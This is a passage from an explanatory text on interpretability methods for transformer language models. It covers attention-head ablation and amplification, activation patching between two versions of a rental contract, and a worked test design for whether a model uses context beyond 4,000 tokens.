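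Jeon and Ham found further evidence by amplifying the part of the long-range heads' output that the short-range heads did not share, in the layers where removal had hurt most. LLaDA-8B's score on Ruler, a set of long-context tests, rose from 26.2 to 29.5. When they instead amplified the part of the short-range heads' output that the long-range heads did not share, the score was 26.0. The benefit may not extend to models that generate text from left to right. On a long-context benchmark, Llama 3.2 3B scored 21.8 without amplification and between 21.1 and 21.9 with different strengths of it.

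In the video-transformer study by Yang and colleagues, removing short-range heads badly hurt action recognition. The two findings are compatible because the tasks need different information.

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review several general problems with removing heads:

- **Unnatural activations.** A head's output may never be zero in normal use, so later layers receive vectors unlike any they saw in training. Replacing the output with its average over many texts reduces this problem, although the average can also be unusual for a particular text.
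- **Backup heads.** Some heads take over only after another head is gone. The accuracy then stays high, even though the model normally relies on the missing head.
- **Joint effects.** Removing heads one at a time misses those that do the same job, like the two that could both fetch the "60 days" clause.
- **Suppression.** Some heads work against an answer, so removing them can improve accuracy.

Testing every combination of heads is impractical. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, so testing them one at a time takes 1,152 runs per text, and testing every pair takes 662,976. It is more practical to remove a group of candidate heads together and compare the effect with that of removing several random groups of the same size from the same layers.

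### Copying activations between inputs

An experimenter can run the model on two texts that differ in a single detail and copy some activations from one run into the other. This avoids some of the unnatural activations that come from substituting zeros or averages, because the copied vectors come from a real input. Their combination with the rest of the run may still be unusual.

The two versions of the rental contract could give notice periods of 60 and 90 days. Suppose the model's score for "60" minus its score for "90" is 4 in the first run and −4 in the second. Suppose also that copying one head's output at the answer position from the second run into the first lowers the difference from 4 to 2. That is 2 of the 8 points separating the runs, so that head's output accounts for 25% of the change.

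The texts have to line up token by token, or the copied vectors will land in the wrong positions. *Lost in the Prompt Order* copies the vectors of answer options between two orderings of the same question and checks that the option tokens match exactly. Copying from an unrelated head or position is the control. Copying between two contracts that differ in an irrelevant detail is also useful, because the answer should then stay at 60.

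This procedure can show where the model carries the difference between 60 and 90, but not what else the model took from the contract, because anything the same in both runs cancels out. A head may also carry enough information to change the answer without being necessary for it, as Gandikota and colleagues found in their experiment with shapes and letters. If several heads carry the number together, copying one may have little effect, so candidate heads need testing as a group here too.

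### A test for context beyond 4,000 tokens

The claim "this model uses context beyond 4,000 tokens" is too vague to refute, because after a negative result one could always try another text. A testable version is "this model's answer to a question about the notice period in a rental contract depends on a clause more than 4,000 tokens earlier." The numbers below are invented, but the procedure would work for similar claims.

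1. Write 300 contracts of about 8,000 tokens, each with the notice period in a single clause 6,000 tokens before the question. In some questions, avoid the clause's own words, so that the model can't find it just by matching them.
2. Make a second version of each contract in which only the notice period changes, for instance from 60 to 90 days. Check that both versions have the same number of tokens.
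3. As a control, make a version in which an irrelevant number changes at the same distance, such as the size of the garage.
4. Make another pair of versions with the clause only 1,000 tokens before the question. This shows whether the model can do the task at all.
5. Before running the test, decide what counts as an effect. Here, an answer has to change to the new notice period in at least 5% of contracts. Record the probabilities of both numbers as well, since they can shift without changing the answer.

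Suppose the answer follows the changed clause in 285 of the 300 contracts when the clause is near and in 210 when it is 6,000 tokens away, and the garage changes the answer in 3. Then the model uses context beyond 4,000 tokens for this task, whatever its attention maps look like. If the answer doesn't follow the clause even at 1,000 tokens, the test is inconclusive, because the model may be bad at questions about contracts.

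To find out how often the model uses distant text in ordinary documents, one can replace everything more than 4,000 tokens back, except the document's first few tokens, with text from a similar document. The results have to include the loss on each token, because an average can hide rare effects like the one with the chapter headings.

To find the responsible heads, one can limit the attention of a group of candidate heads to the last 4,000 tokens and compare the result with that for random groups of the same size from the same layers. If the candidates are responsible, the limit should have an effect when the clause is 6,000 tokens away but not when it is 1,000 tokens away. If it has no effect at either distance, that counts against this choice of heads but not against the original claim, because other heads may carry the information instead, or it may travel in several shorter steps.

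The claim would be refuted if the model followed the changed clause reliably at 1,000 tokens but in none of the 300 contracts at 6,000, with probabilities that moved no more than they do for the garage. With no changed answers in 300 independent trials, the true rate of changed answers is below about 1% with 95% confidence, well under the 5% set in advance.
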